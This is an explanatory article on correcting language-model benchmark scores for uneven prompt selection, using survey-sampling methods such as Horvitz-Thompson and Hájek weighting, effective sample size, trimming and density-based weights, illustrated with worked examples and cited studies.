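# Reweighting AI Benchmark Scores for Uneven Prompt Coverage

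## What does an average benchmark score assume about its prompts?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives each item as a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction, or a document with a task attached. The scoring rule converts the model's response into a number, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaderboards rank models by their overall scores. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school mathematics word problems, and a response scores 1 only if it matches the reference answer exactly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a wider phenomenon, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical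 reasoning.

A benchmark's overall score is usually a plain average. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to collect each model's response to every prompt, score the responses, and rank the models by their average scores. Counting every prompt equally treats the prompts as a representative sample of some larger body of requests. For a user, the relevant body is the deployment distribution, the mix of requests a model will receive in a stated use. A law firm and a software company have different deployment distributions, and no single set of prompts can mirror both.

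### What the plain average estimates

Suppose a company's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a month, 8,000 for help with writing and 2,000 for help with code. An evaluator picks 100 at random from each group and scores a model on all 200. The model succeeds on 90% of the writing prompts and 60% of the coding prompts, so its plain average is 75%. Over the month's actual requests it would succeed on about 84%, because 80% of them are for help with writing. The 75% average is accurate for a workload split evenly between writing and code.

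The general rule takes two symbols. Let yₖ be the model's score on request k, and let πₖ be the chance that request k ends up in the benchmark. If the evaluator could repeat the selection many times, always taking the same number of prompts, the plain average would centre on

(sum of πₖyₖ over all requests) ÷ (sum of πₖ over all requests).

This is an average over every request in the population, with each request weighted in proportion to its chance of selection, πₖ. When all the chances are equal, it is the mean score over the population. When they are unequal, the plain average differs from that mean by the covariance between πₖ and the score yₖ, divided by the average πₖ. In the company's case, the evaluator was four times as likely to pick each coding request as each writing request, and the model was worse at coding. The formula gives a plain average of 75%, nine points below the population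 mean of 84%.

If a model's scores are unrelated to the prompts' chances of selection, its average is free of the error even when those chances are unequal. But two models on the same leaderboard will rarely both meet this condition, and only equal chances rule out the error for every model.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates the same arithmetic with a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Both averages are correct; the first counts every span equally, and the second weights each span by its length. Gans uses the example to argue that users meet a model's weak regions more often than a benchmark average suggests. That conclusion depends on the weak regions also being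 wide, and in the company's case the error ran the other way.

### The vocabulary of sampling

Opinion pollsters have dealt with uneven selection for about a century, and their terms apply to benchmarks almost unchanged. The table compares the company's assistant with a poll in a town of 10,000 adults, 8,000 in the centre and 2,000 in outlying villages. The pollster interviews 100 people from the centre and 100 from the villages.

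| Term | In the poll | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Target population: everything the result should describe | All 10,000 adults | All 10,000 requests in the month |
| Sampling frame: the list from which the sample comes | The electoral roll, which omits adults who never registered | The request log, which omits users who opted out of storage |
| Inclusion probability (π): the chance that a given unit enters the sample | 1 in 20 for a villager, 1 in 80 for someone in the centre | 1 in 20 for a coding request, 1 in 80 for a writing request |
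| Design weight (1/π): how many units one sampled unit stands for | 20 for a villager, 80 for someone in the centre | 20 for a coding prompt, 80 for a writing prompt |
| Estimand: the quantity one wants to know | The share of all adults who favour a new road | The share of the month's requests on which the model succeeds |

The probabilities in the table assume that the list is complete. Multiplying each score by its design weight, adding the results and dividing by 10,000 recovers the 84%. This calculation is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the basic tool of weighted surveys.

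Reweighting can't correct for units that the sampling frame leaves out. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give the example of a web survey, whose frame omits households without internet access. Those households have an inclusion probability of zero, so their weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. The condition that rules this out, called positivity, is that every kind of unit has some chance of selection.

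Defining the estimand also takes more care than it seems to. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows the concept from guidelines for clinical trials and asks evaluators to state the population, how the data were collected, the metric, and the method of aggregation. In one of its examples, which of two models is better at following formatting instructions depends on how hard the users' requests are. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the benchmark's easy questions and 36% of its hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral's average is higher, at 62.5% to Llama's 62%. If 60% of the questions are easy, Llama's is higher, at 67.2% to 66%.

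### How prompts get into benchmarks

Few benchmarks draw their prompts at random. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 17.1% used random sampling, and 7.0% used it alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning that the builders took whatever dataset was at hand. The most common approach, used in 55.2%, was to define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. This can give good coverage, but it leaves no record of how likely any given request was to be included. Statisticians call the result a non-probability sample.

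Choosing prompts for convenience can also skew a benchmark's coverage. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from AIME problems gives little evidence about performance on problems with large numbers, where language models struggle.

A benchmark's mix of questions can differ widely from what users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 3,100 benchmark questions, which language models had generated from textbooks, with about 6,100 climate questions that people had put to chatbots. The share of questions about atmospheric science was some 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users. Simple fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more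 than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Climate policy and the energy transition, both common among users, were almost absent from the benchmark. Half of the user questions came from a single French service, which might have skewed the results, but the three chatbot logs had very similar topic mixes. Fact lookup was also overrepresented within atmospheric science, so correcting the mix of topics alone would not correct the mix of question types.

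The other comparison concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) maps tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Employment is a debatable yardstick, since programmers may well send agents far more requests than managers do. The paper also compares the benchmarks with total pay, which gives a different target. Each target suits some purposes, so whoever uses the score should choose between them.

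### Bias, repetition and noise

Critics of benchmarks often fail to distinguish three faults: an unrepresentative mix of prompts, prompts that repeat one another, and too few prompts. Each needs a different remedy, and weighting addresses only one of them.

An unrepresentative mix of prompts causes bias, an error that adding more prompts does not remove. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* using PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which users rated every response, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The correlation between selection and rating was tiny (0.029 when the sample covered 5% of the data), but the error in estimated satisfaction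 persisted as the samples grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because larger samples produce narrower intervals around the wrong value.

Repetition means that a benchmark provides less information than its prompt count suggests. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computes the standard error of an average score, the usual measure of its random error, with and without accounting for such groups. On DROP, accounting for them tripled the standard error, which makes the 9,622 questions about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. Repetition does not necessarily bias the average. If users also ask the same thing in many forms, a repetitive benchmark may match their prompts well.

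Noise is the chance error that comes from testing a model on a small sample of prompts. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so a model that solves 80% of them has a margin of error of about six points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard formula for such margins makes them too narrow on sets of fewer than a few hundred prompts. Noise can also change rankings. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports drawing 1,000 random sets of 100 prompts from one pool of image questions. On two of the tasks, the order of the models could change completely from one set to another. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, reports a reanalysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction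 for the number of comparisons.

Weighting can correct the bias if the weights are right and the benchmark includes every kind of request. It can also reduce the influence of a kind of request that repeated prompts have made more common in the benchmark than in deployment, but it cannot add the information that those prompts lack. Weighting usually increases noise, because a few heavily weighted prompts then determine much of the result.

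### Where the randomness comes from

A margin of error assumes that something was random, and statisticians have two accounts of what that was. In design-based inference, the population is a finite list of units with fixed values, and only the selection of units is random. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) traces this approach to Jerzy Neyman's work in the 1920s and 1930s. It gives the example of a researcher who lists ten historical rebel groups in Colombia, shuffles the list and surveys the first three. The shuffle gives each group an inclusion probability of 3 in 10, and the method works without any assumption about how membership varies between groups.

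The counterpart for a language model is a list of prompts, each with a fixed score. Models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so each score has to be the model's average over many runs, which adds a little noise.

Model-based inference treats the scores as random. The analyst assumes that a probability model generated the observed scores, often by imagining an infinite "superpopulation" from which the sample was drawn. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) quotes the statistician known as Student, who wrote in 1908 that such a population "need not actually exist". Miller's error bars use this approach, treating benchmark questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite superpopulation.

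The choice of account hardly affects the arithmetic when every unit had the same chance of being sampled. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), a paper on combining human labels with machine predictions, notes that the two accounts give equivalent variance estimates in large simple random samples. The choice matters when selection was uneven, because the imagined supply of questions has the same mix as the benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all potential questions similar to them. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, but it still reflects the benchmark's mix. If half the benchmark is coding, so is half the imagined supply, and the company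 with 20% coding requests gets an estimate for the wrong mix, however carefully its margin of error is calculated.

A design-based correction avoids this by using the real inclusion probabilities, but most benchmarks have no record of them. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators draw proper random samples from now on. For existing benchmarks, an analyst has to model either how prompts got into the benchmark or how scores vary across requests. Kawano and colleagues warn that an analyst cannot tell from the scored prompts alone whether a model of the selection is correct.

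How much this should concern someone reading a leaderboard depends on whether the correct weights would change the order of the models or only move all the scores up or down together. It also depends on whether anyone can find out what those weights are.

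## How does inverse-probability weighting work, and what does it guarantee?

An evaluator who picks prompts by a known random procedure does not have to guess the weights. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave inverse-probability weighting its general form. They worked out the method for samples in which no unit can appear twice, which is the usual case for a benchmark. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea to a 1943 suggestion by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz that a sampled unit should count for more if units of its type rarely enter the sample.

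### The estimator and its proof

For a population of N requests, with yₖ again standing for the score on request k and πₖ for its inclusion probability, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the mean score is

(1/N) × (sum of yₖ/πₖ over the sampled requests).

The proof that this is unbiased takes a few lines. Let Iₖ equal 1 if request k enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimate can then run over the whole population, because requests outside the sample add zero:

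(1/N) × (sum of Iₖyₖ/πₖ over all N requests).

The scores and probabilities are fixed, so only Iₖ changes from one draw to the next. Its average over all possible draws is πₖ by definition. Replacing Iₖ with πₖ cancels the πₖ in the denominator and leaves (1/N) × (sum of yₖ), the population mean.

The argument holds only if the evaluator knows πₖ for every sampled request and πₖ is above zero for every request in the population, a condition called positivity.

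The proof requires no assumptions about the scores, and πₖ may even depend on them. Suppose a benchmark builder keeps every prompt that an older model fails and a random tenth of those it solves. The resulting benchmark is much harder than the original pool, but giving the failed prompts a weight of 1 and the solved prompts a weight of 10 recovers the pool's mean score for any model. If the builder drops every prompt that the older model solves, no weights can recover that mean.

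To estimate the margin of error, an evaluator also needs to know the chance that each pair of requests enters the sample together. Dagdoug and Haziza note that the standard unbiased variance estimate requires this chance to be above zero for every pair. Taking every fiftieth request from a log, starting at a random point, breaks this condition because neighbouring requests can never appear together. The estimated score is still unbiased, but the usual formula for its error no longer applies.

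### Basu's elephants

"Unbiased" describes the average over all the samples that a procedure could produce, but an evaluator has only one of them. The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated the difference in 1971 with a story about a circus, in *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling, Part One*, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011).

A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. An elephant called Sambo was of average weight three years earlier, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample, and they agree on a lottery that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The lottery selects Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99.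 If it had selected the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

If every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, the true total is 250 tonnes. The procedure gives 5.05 tonnes in 99% of draws and 24,500 tonnes in the other 1%. The long-run average is exactly 250 tonnes, but as Alan Welsh points out in *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample. For such cases, Basu proposed a check he called face validity, in which the surveyor subtracts the observed amount from the estimate and asks whether the remainder is believable for everything else. The 5.05-tonne estimate fails this check because it leaves only about 50 kilograms for the other 49 elephants.

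Welsh's commentary in DasGupta's volume describes several ways statisticians have answered Basu. Jaroslav Hájek, in the published discussion of the essay, kept the lottery but changed the estimator. Since the owner has the old weights, the sensible estimate is the herd's old total multiplied by the ratio of the selected elephant's current weight to its old weight. This ratio estimator is slightly biased, but it gives a reasonable answer whichever elephant the lottery picks. Others would change the lottery, because Horvitz-Thompson works best when a unit's value is roughly proportional to its chance of selection, which makes yₖ/πₖ about the same for every unit. The circus lottery was far from this, since it made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be selected as another elephant of similar size.

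Basu concluded, more radically, that the analysis should not depend on the sampling design at all. He preferred a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the unweighed elephants. For a benchmark, this means trusting a statistical model of how the untested requests would have scored. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (An, Dagdoug and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of relying on a model in this way, which is that estimates can be very precise if the model is right but biased if it is wrong. Most survey statisticians have kept relying on the sampling design and used better estimators. The elephant example is a good argument against choosing an estimator only because it is unbiased, but a weaker argument against weighting, since a small change to the formula removes the absurd result.

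### The Hájek estimator

The change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

(sum of yₖ/πₖ over the sample) ÷ (sum of 1/πₖ over the sample).

This is the Hájek estimator. In a sample of one elephant, the inverse-probability weight cancels, so the estimated mean is that elephant's body weight and the estimated total is 50 times that, as the owner wanted.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate can give a perfect model a score above 100%, which the Hájek estimate avoids. Suppose a log holds 9,000 routine requests and 1,000 hard ones. Each routine request enters the test set with probability 1/90 and each hard one with probability 1/10, independently of the others. On average this gives 100 of each, but one draw might give 110 routine and 95 hard. The weights then add up to 10,850 instead of 10,000. For a model that answers everything correctly, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate divides 10,850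 by 10,000 and gives 108.5%, while the Hájek estimate divides by the sum of the weights and gives 100%.

The same fluctuation affects ordinary models. If a model's true success rate is 90% on routine requests and 40% on hard ones, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from such a draw has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for the Hájek estimate. Zhao explains that a draw with too many heavily weighted units raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Hájek estimate, so the two increases offset each other. This improvement is typical for averages of scores well above zero, but it isn't guaranteed for every population.

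Another advantage of the Hájek form is that an evaluator needs only the relative probabilities, not the size of the population, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the estimate. The estimate has a small bias because it divides one random quantity by another, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows. Horvitz-Thompson is the natural choice for totals, such as the number of failures in a month. When the evaluator fixes the number of prompts from each group in advance, the weights always sum to N and the two estimators agree.

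### An example in which the leader changes

Suppose the evaluator draws exactly 100 routine and 100 hard requests from the same log and tests two models on all 200. Each routine request has a weight of 90, and each hard request has a weight of 10.

| | Routine, right out of 100 | Hard, right out of 100 | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65% | 85% |
| Model B | 86 | 60 | 73% | 83.4% |

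For model A, the weighted average is (90 × 90 + 10 × 40) ÷ 10,000, or 85%. Model B leads by 8 points in the plain average but trails by 1.6 in the weighted one. B is much better at hard requests, which make up half the test set but only a tenth of the log.

A lead of 1.6 points may be chance, though. For a stratified sample like this one, the variance of the weighted gap is the sum, over the two groups, of

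(share of the log)² × (variance of the gap on one prompt) ÷ (number of prompts tested).

If the two models' successes within each group are unrelated, the variance on one routine prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.21. On one hard prompt it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. The calculation is then

0.81 × 0.21/100 + 0.01 × 0.48/100 ≈ 0.00175.

The square root gives a standard error of about 4.2 points. A 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −6.6 to 9.8 points.

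However, both models answered the same prompts, and models tend to succeed on many of the same ones, which makes the gap between their scores less noisy. Given the totals, the standard error is smallest if A solves every routine prompt that B solves and B solves every hard prompt that A solves. Even then it is 1.8 points, which is larger than the lead, so these 200 prompts are not enough to determine which model is better on the log, however their successes overlap.

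The results do show that the prompt mix matters. Weighting moves the gap by 9.6 points in A's favour, with a standard error of at most 4.4 points regardless of how the two models' successes overlap. The evaluator can therefore say that B's 8-point lead does not accurately describe the log, but not yet that A is ahead.

### The price in variance

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the weighted gap, about 97% of its variance in the first calculation, comes from the 100 routine prompts. They carry 90% of the weight. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a quick measure of this kind of loss, the effective sample size:

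(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 10,000² ÷ 820,000, or about 122. By this measure, the 200 weighted prompts are equivalent to about 122 equally weighted ones. A single extreme weight can reduce the effective sample size much further. If 199 prompts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 200, it is about 4.

Kish's formula uses only the weights. It assumes that scores are equally variable whatever their weight, and it ignores the precision gained by fixing the number of prompts from each group, so it is only approximate for stratified designs. In the example, it underestimates the precision of the weighted score. Computing the variances directly shows that the score is about as precise as a simple random sample of 170 requests for model A and 140 for model B. The formula is most useful as a warning of low precision before anyone has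 scored the prompts.

A common remedy for extreme weights is trimming, which means capping them at some maximum. This lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. Suppose the evaluator caps the routine prompts' weight at 50. The effective sample size rises from 122 to about 138, and the standard error of the gap falls from 4.2 to 4.0 points. But routine requests now count for 83% of the result instead of 90%, and one model's 1.6-point lead disappears, leaving the two tied at 81.7%.

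Trimming is a poor trade-off here because the large weights belong to half the sample and reflect what users really ask. It makes more sense when a handful of prompts have enormous weights. In both cases the cap on the weights is a judgement, and an evaluator who sets it after seeing the scores can choose which model wins. It is safer to set the cap beforehand and publish the untrimmed result as well.

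### A test set with recorded probabilities

Few evaluations outside official surveys have kept the probabilities that this method needs. The clearest recent example comes from weather forecasting. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use satellite pictures to predict radar images of rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead. Researchers in this field often fill their test sets with rainy cases, because heavy rain is rare and matters most.

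The team built one such test set by random sampling that favored rain. A completely dry sequence of radar images had a 0.4% chance of being included, and the chance rose with the amount of rain, up to 100%. They stored each sequence's probability and used its inverse as the weight, so the weights could range from 1 to 250. They also drew a second test set uniformly at random from the same months of 2020. Each set held 122,644 sequences. If weighting works, the weighted scores from the first set should match the unweighted scores from the second.

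They tested two models with the same architecture and amount of training data, one trained on rain-heavy data and the other on a uniform sample. The table gives three of the scores. Frequency bias is the area of forecast rain divided by the area of observed rain, so 1 is ideal. The critical success index is the number of hits (correct rain forecasts) divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, so higher is better. The ensemble error compares the model's 20 forecasts for each case with what happened, ignoring differences below the light-rain threshold, and lower is better.

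| Score | Model's training data | Uniform test set | Rainy test set, unweighted | Rainy test set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, light rain or more | Rain-heavy | 1.541 | 0.688 | 1.540 |
| Frequency bias, light rain or more | Uniform | 1.379 | 0.587 | 1.374 |
| Critical success index, light rain or more | Rain-heavy | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.198 |
| Critical success index, light rain or more | Uniform | 0.171 | 0.299 | 0.172 |
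| Ensemble error | Rain-heavy | 0.627 | 3.911 | 0.635 |
| Ensemble error | Uniform | 0.661 | 4.318 | 0.669 |

The weighted scores closely match the uniform ones. Both models seem to forecast too little rain in the unweighted scores, but the weighted scores show that both forecast too much at the light-rain threshold. A developer who relied on the unweighted scores would have adjusted the models in the wrong direction.

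Weighting changed almost every score, but it changed which model did better on only one measure, the frequency bias for light rain. Values closer to 1 are better on this measure. On the unweighted rainy set, the model with rain-heavy training did better, with 0.688 against 0.587. After weighting, the other model did better, with 1.374 against 1.540. The model with rain-heavy training was ahead with or without weights on the critical success index, the ensemble error, and the frequency bias for moderate and strong rain.

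Weighting had a larger effect on a choice between settings of a single model. The team tried values of 1, 2 and 4 for the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the satellite input steers the forecast. As the scale rises from 1 to 4, the ensemble error falls from 3.911 to 3.453 on the unweighted rainy set but rises from 0.627 to 0.916 on the uniform set. Metzl and colleagues report that the weighted estimates reproduce the uniform results here too, so a developer with the stored probabilities would choose 1, while one using the unweighted scores would choose 4.

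Weighting caused little visible increase in variance. For the first model's frequency bias, the 95% interval is 1.42 to 1.70 from the weighted set and 1.41 to 1.71 from the uniform one. The large weights belong to dry sequences, which probably contribute little to counts of rain, and each week's weather affects both test sets alike. Kish's formula would not have predicted this, because it ignores the content of the prompts, which here are radar sequences.

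The study compares one training run of each kind, so its intervals leave out the variation between runs, which limits it as evidence about models. It is still strong evidence about weighting, because the selection depended directly on the outcome, which is the hardest kind of selection to correct without recorded probabilities.

The same paper gives examples of what happens when the records are missing or only partly used. SEVIR, a storm dataset used in many rain-forecasting papers, contains events its curators picked. Some candidate events had no chance of inclusion, so no weighting can turn its scores into estimates for ordinary weather. DGMR, a rain-forecasting model from 2021, was the only earlier work in the paper's survey to use inverse-probability weights. Its developers published a weighted chart indicating that the model forecasts too much rain beside an unweighted chart indicating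 that it forecasts too little, but they did not comment on the difference.

Most language-model benchmarks resemble SEVIR in that their builders did not pick items at random. On Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, the operators can set the probability that a given pair of models appears, but they do not control which prompts users submit. Analysts who want to weight such prompts have to estimate the weights.

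### Unequal sampling to save labels

A designer can choose unequal selection probabilities on purpose to estimate scores more precisely from a fixed number of requests. The classic rule, from Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. If the successes of models A and B are unrelated, estimating the gap between them this way means testing about 171 routine and 29 hard requests instead of 100 of each, which lowers the standard error from 4.2 to 3.4 points. The even split would still be better for an evaluator who mainly wants to compare the models on hard requests.

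Machine-learning researchers have extended the idea to cases where running a model is cheap and grading its answers is expensive. In active testing, the evaluator chooses which test items to label, usually one at a time, favouring items on which the model's score is hard to predict, and then weights the scores to undo the preference. Active statistical inference adds a cheap prediction of every score, perhaps from an automatic grader. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, credit the method to a 2024 paper by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès, and mention later work that applies it to evaluating AI models. The procedure has four steps:

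1. Predict the score of every item in the pool.
2. Give each item a probability of human grading, higher where the prediction seems likely to be wrong.
3. Draw the items and have people grade them.
4. Average the predictions over the whole pool, then add the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the mean prediction error.

The last step makes the result unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the proof for scores applies equally to errors. Good predictions leave small errors, which have little variance even with large weights. However, the predictions must be fixed in advance. An and colleagues show that training the predictor on the same graded items can bring the bias back, because its predictions then depend on which items the lottery chose. They address this with cross-fitting, where each item's prediction comes from a model trained on other items.

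Most versions of active inference decide whether to grade each item by a separate weighted coin toss, so the number of graded items is random. This can add noise to the estimate, as with the perfect model that scored 108.5%, and can also exceed the budget. Skalnes and Oberst replace the coin tosses with a design from survey sampling that always selects the intended number of items and preserves each item's inclusion probability. They prove that in large samples the estimate's variance under this design is never higher than with separate coin tosses, and show that it can be much lower when the predictions are poor. They also warn that probabilities based on a very bad predictor can give a less precise estimate than a simple random sample.

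The guarantee applies to the pool from which the evaluator draws. If the pool is an existing benchmark, active inference estimates the score that the model would have received had people graded the whole benchmark. In the routine-and-hard example, someone who grades 50 of the 200 prompts this way gets an unbiased estimate of model A's 65% on those 200 prompts, which is still 20 points below its 85% on the log. The theory can also provide confidence intervals for a wider population, but only if the pool was randomly sampled from that population.

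If requests were drawn from the log into the pool at random with known probabilities, the evaluator can correct for both stages of selection by multiplying the probabilities. A routine request with a 1/90 chance of entering the pool and then a 1/4 chance of human grading has an overall probability of 1/360, so it gets a weight of 360.

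## Is it a fault when benchmark prompts cluster?

Few benchmarks record the probability of selecting each prompt, but anyone can check whether the finished set has clusters of similar prompts. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and 231 of them come from the web framework Django. A cluster like this is a fault only if it takes up a larger share of the benchmark than the same kind of request does in deployment. A faithful sample of an uneven population is also uneven, so clustering alone is not an error or a reason to give those prompts less weight.

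### Why density alone gives the wrong weight

Let x stand for the recorded features of a prompt, such as its topic and length. Let q(x) be the density of such prompts in the deployment distribution, meaning how common they are there, and let p(x) be their density in the benchmark. If a request of kind x enters the benchmark with probability π(x), then

p(x) = q(x) × π(x) ÷ (average π over all requests in deployment).

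So a benchmark can have many prompts of one kind because users send many of them, because the selection favoured them, or both. Rearranging gives

1/π(x) = [q(x) ÷ p(x)] ÷ (average π).

The average is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the Hájek estimator. Weighting by the density ratio q/p therefore gives the same result as weighting by 1/π. In the earlier example, routine requests made up 90% of the log and 50% of the test set, a ratio of 1.8. Hard requests made up 10% of the log and 50% of the test set, a ratio of 0.2. These ratios are in the same nine-to-one proportion as the design weights of 90 and 10.

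The ratio is still usable when the builders wrote the prompts themselves rather than selecting real requests. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), for example, describes a method that predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one towards the new prompts.

If p equals q everywhere, every prompt gets the same weight, however clustered the two distributions are. On a leaderboard such as Arena, where users submit the prompts, some clustering reflects what those users want.

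Weighting by 1/p does not use q. The p in the weight cancels the p in the sample, so the weighted average converges to the mean score over the feature space, with regions of equal size counting equally. This mean is the right measure for requests spread evenly over all possible features, but no user's requests are spread that way. Requests for sonnets about plumbing regulations would have to be as common as requests to shorten an email, if the two took up equal amounts of the space.

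To see the damage, suppose 70% of a benchmark's prompts fall in region one of the feature space and 30% in region two, and that deployment has the same mix.

| | Region one | Region two | Plain average | Inverse-density average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The plain average is correct here, and it puts A ahead by 2.5 points. Inverse-density weights divide each region's influence by its share of the prompts, so each region counts for half of the score. This wrongly puts B ahead by 2.5 points.

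The half-and-half split also assumes that the two regions are equally large. Under 1/p weights, a region's influence equals its share of the feature space, and B leads only if region one fills less than 60% of that space. A region's size is interpretable for a feature such as prompt length, but for the features analysts usually use, it depends on the software that places the prompts in the space.

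### How analysts compute the density

That software is usually a text-embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how different the texts are. A kernel then converts this distance into a similarity score, which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as points get farther apart.

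Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use this approach to weight whole benchmarks within a large collection. They embed a short description of each benchmark and compute

similarity of i and j = exp(−d² ÷ 2h²), where d is the distance between them;

local density of i = the sum of its similarities to every item, including itself;

weight of i = (1 ÷ local density of i) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ local density over all items).

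An item with no neighbours has a local density of 1. Five identical items far from everything else each have a local density of 5, so each gets a fifth of the weight and together they count as one item. The same formula works for single prompts.

The bandwidth h sets how close two items must be to count as neighbours. If h is very small, only exact copies are neighbours, and every other item keeps its full weight. If h is very large, all items are neighbours, so their densities are equal and so are their weights. Exact copies aside, the weighted score differs from the plain average only at intermediate values of h, where the difference can change which model ranks first. Suppose 100 prompts are split 70 and 30 between the two regions above, and two prompts are 0.5 apart if they share a region and 1 apart if they don't.

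| Bandwidth h | Weight on region one | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 | 67% | 70.0% | 68.3% |

Model A leads at the smallest and largest bandwidths, and model B leads at the middle one. Neither the scores nor the prompts give a reason to prefer one of these bandwidths. Lin and Lin set the bandwidth h to a quarter of the median distance between items. In this example h is 0.125, which leaves region one with 69.7% of the weight and A in the lead. Lin and Lin acknowledge that their rule mostly affects near-identical items and barely changes the balance between broad topics.

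The choice of embedding matters as well. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested a coarser method related to inverse-density weighting, which either keeps or drops each prompt. They linked every pair of prompts closer than some threshold and kept the largest set they could find with no linked pairs. For four benchmarks and six embedding models, they compared the ranking of 66 models on the remaining prompts with the ranking on all of them.

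At mild thresholds, the method removed 64–82% of the prompts and the two rankings still correlated at 0.97–0.98. At aggressive thresholds, the correlation fell to 0.67–0.81. A setting passed if the correlation was at least 0.70 and repeated runs agreed closely. Of the settings that used large embedding models, 82.5% passed, compared with 67.4% of those that used small ones.

Much of the change in rankings probably comes from having fewer prompts, because random subsets of the same size were on average only slightly closer to the full ranking. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether evening out the coverage changes rankings, but its results on topics are more informative. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 14 subject categories, thinning cut mathematics from 12.5% of the prompts to 6.4% and raised biology from 5.9% to 11.7%. An equal split would give each category 7.1%.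 Spreading the prompts evenly across the embedding space thus gave the subjects new, unequal weights that nobody had chosen.

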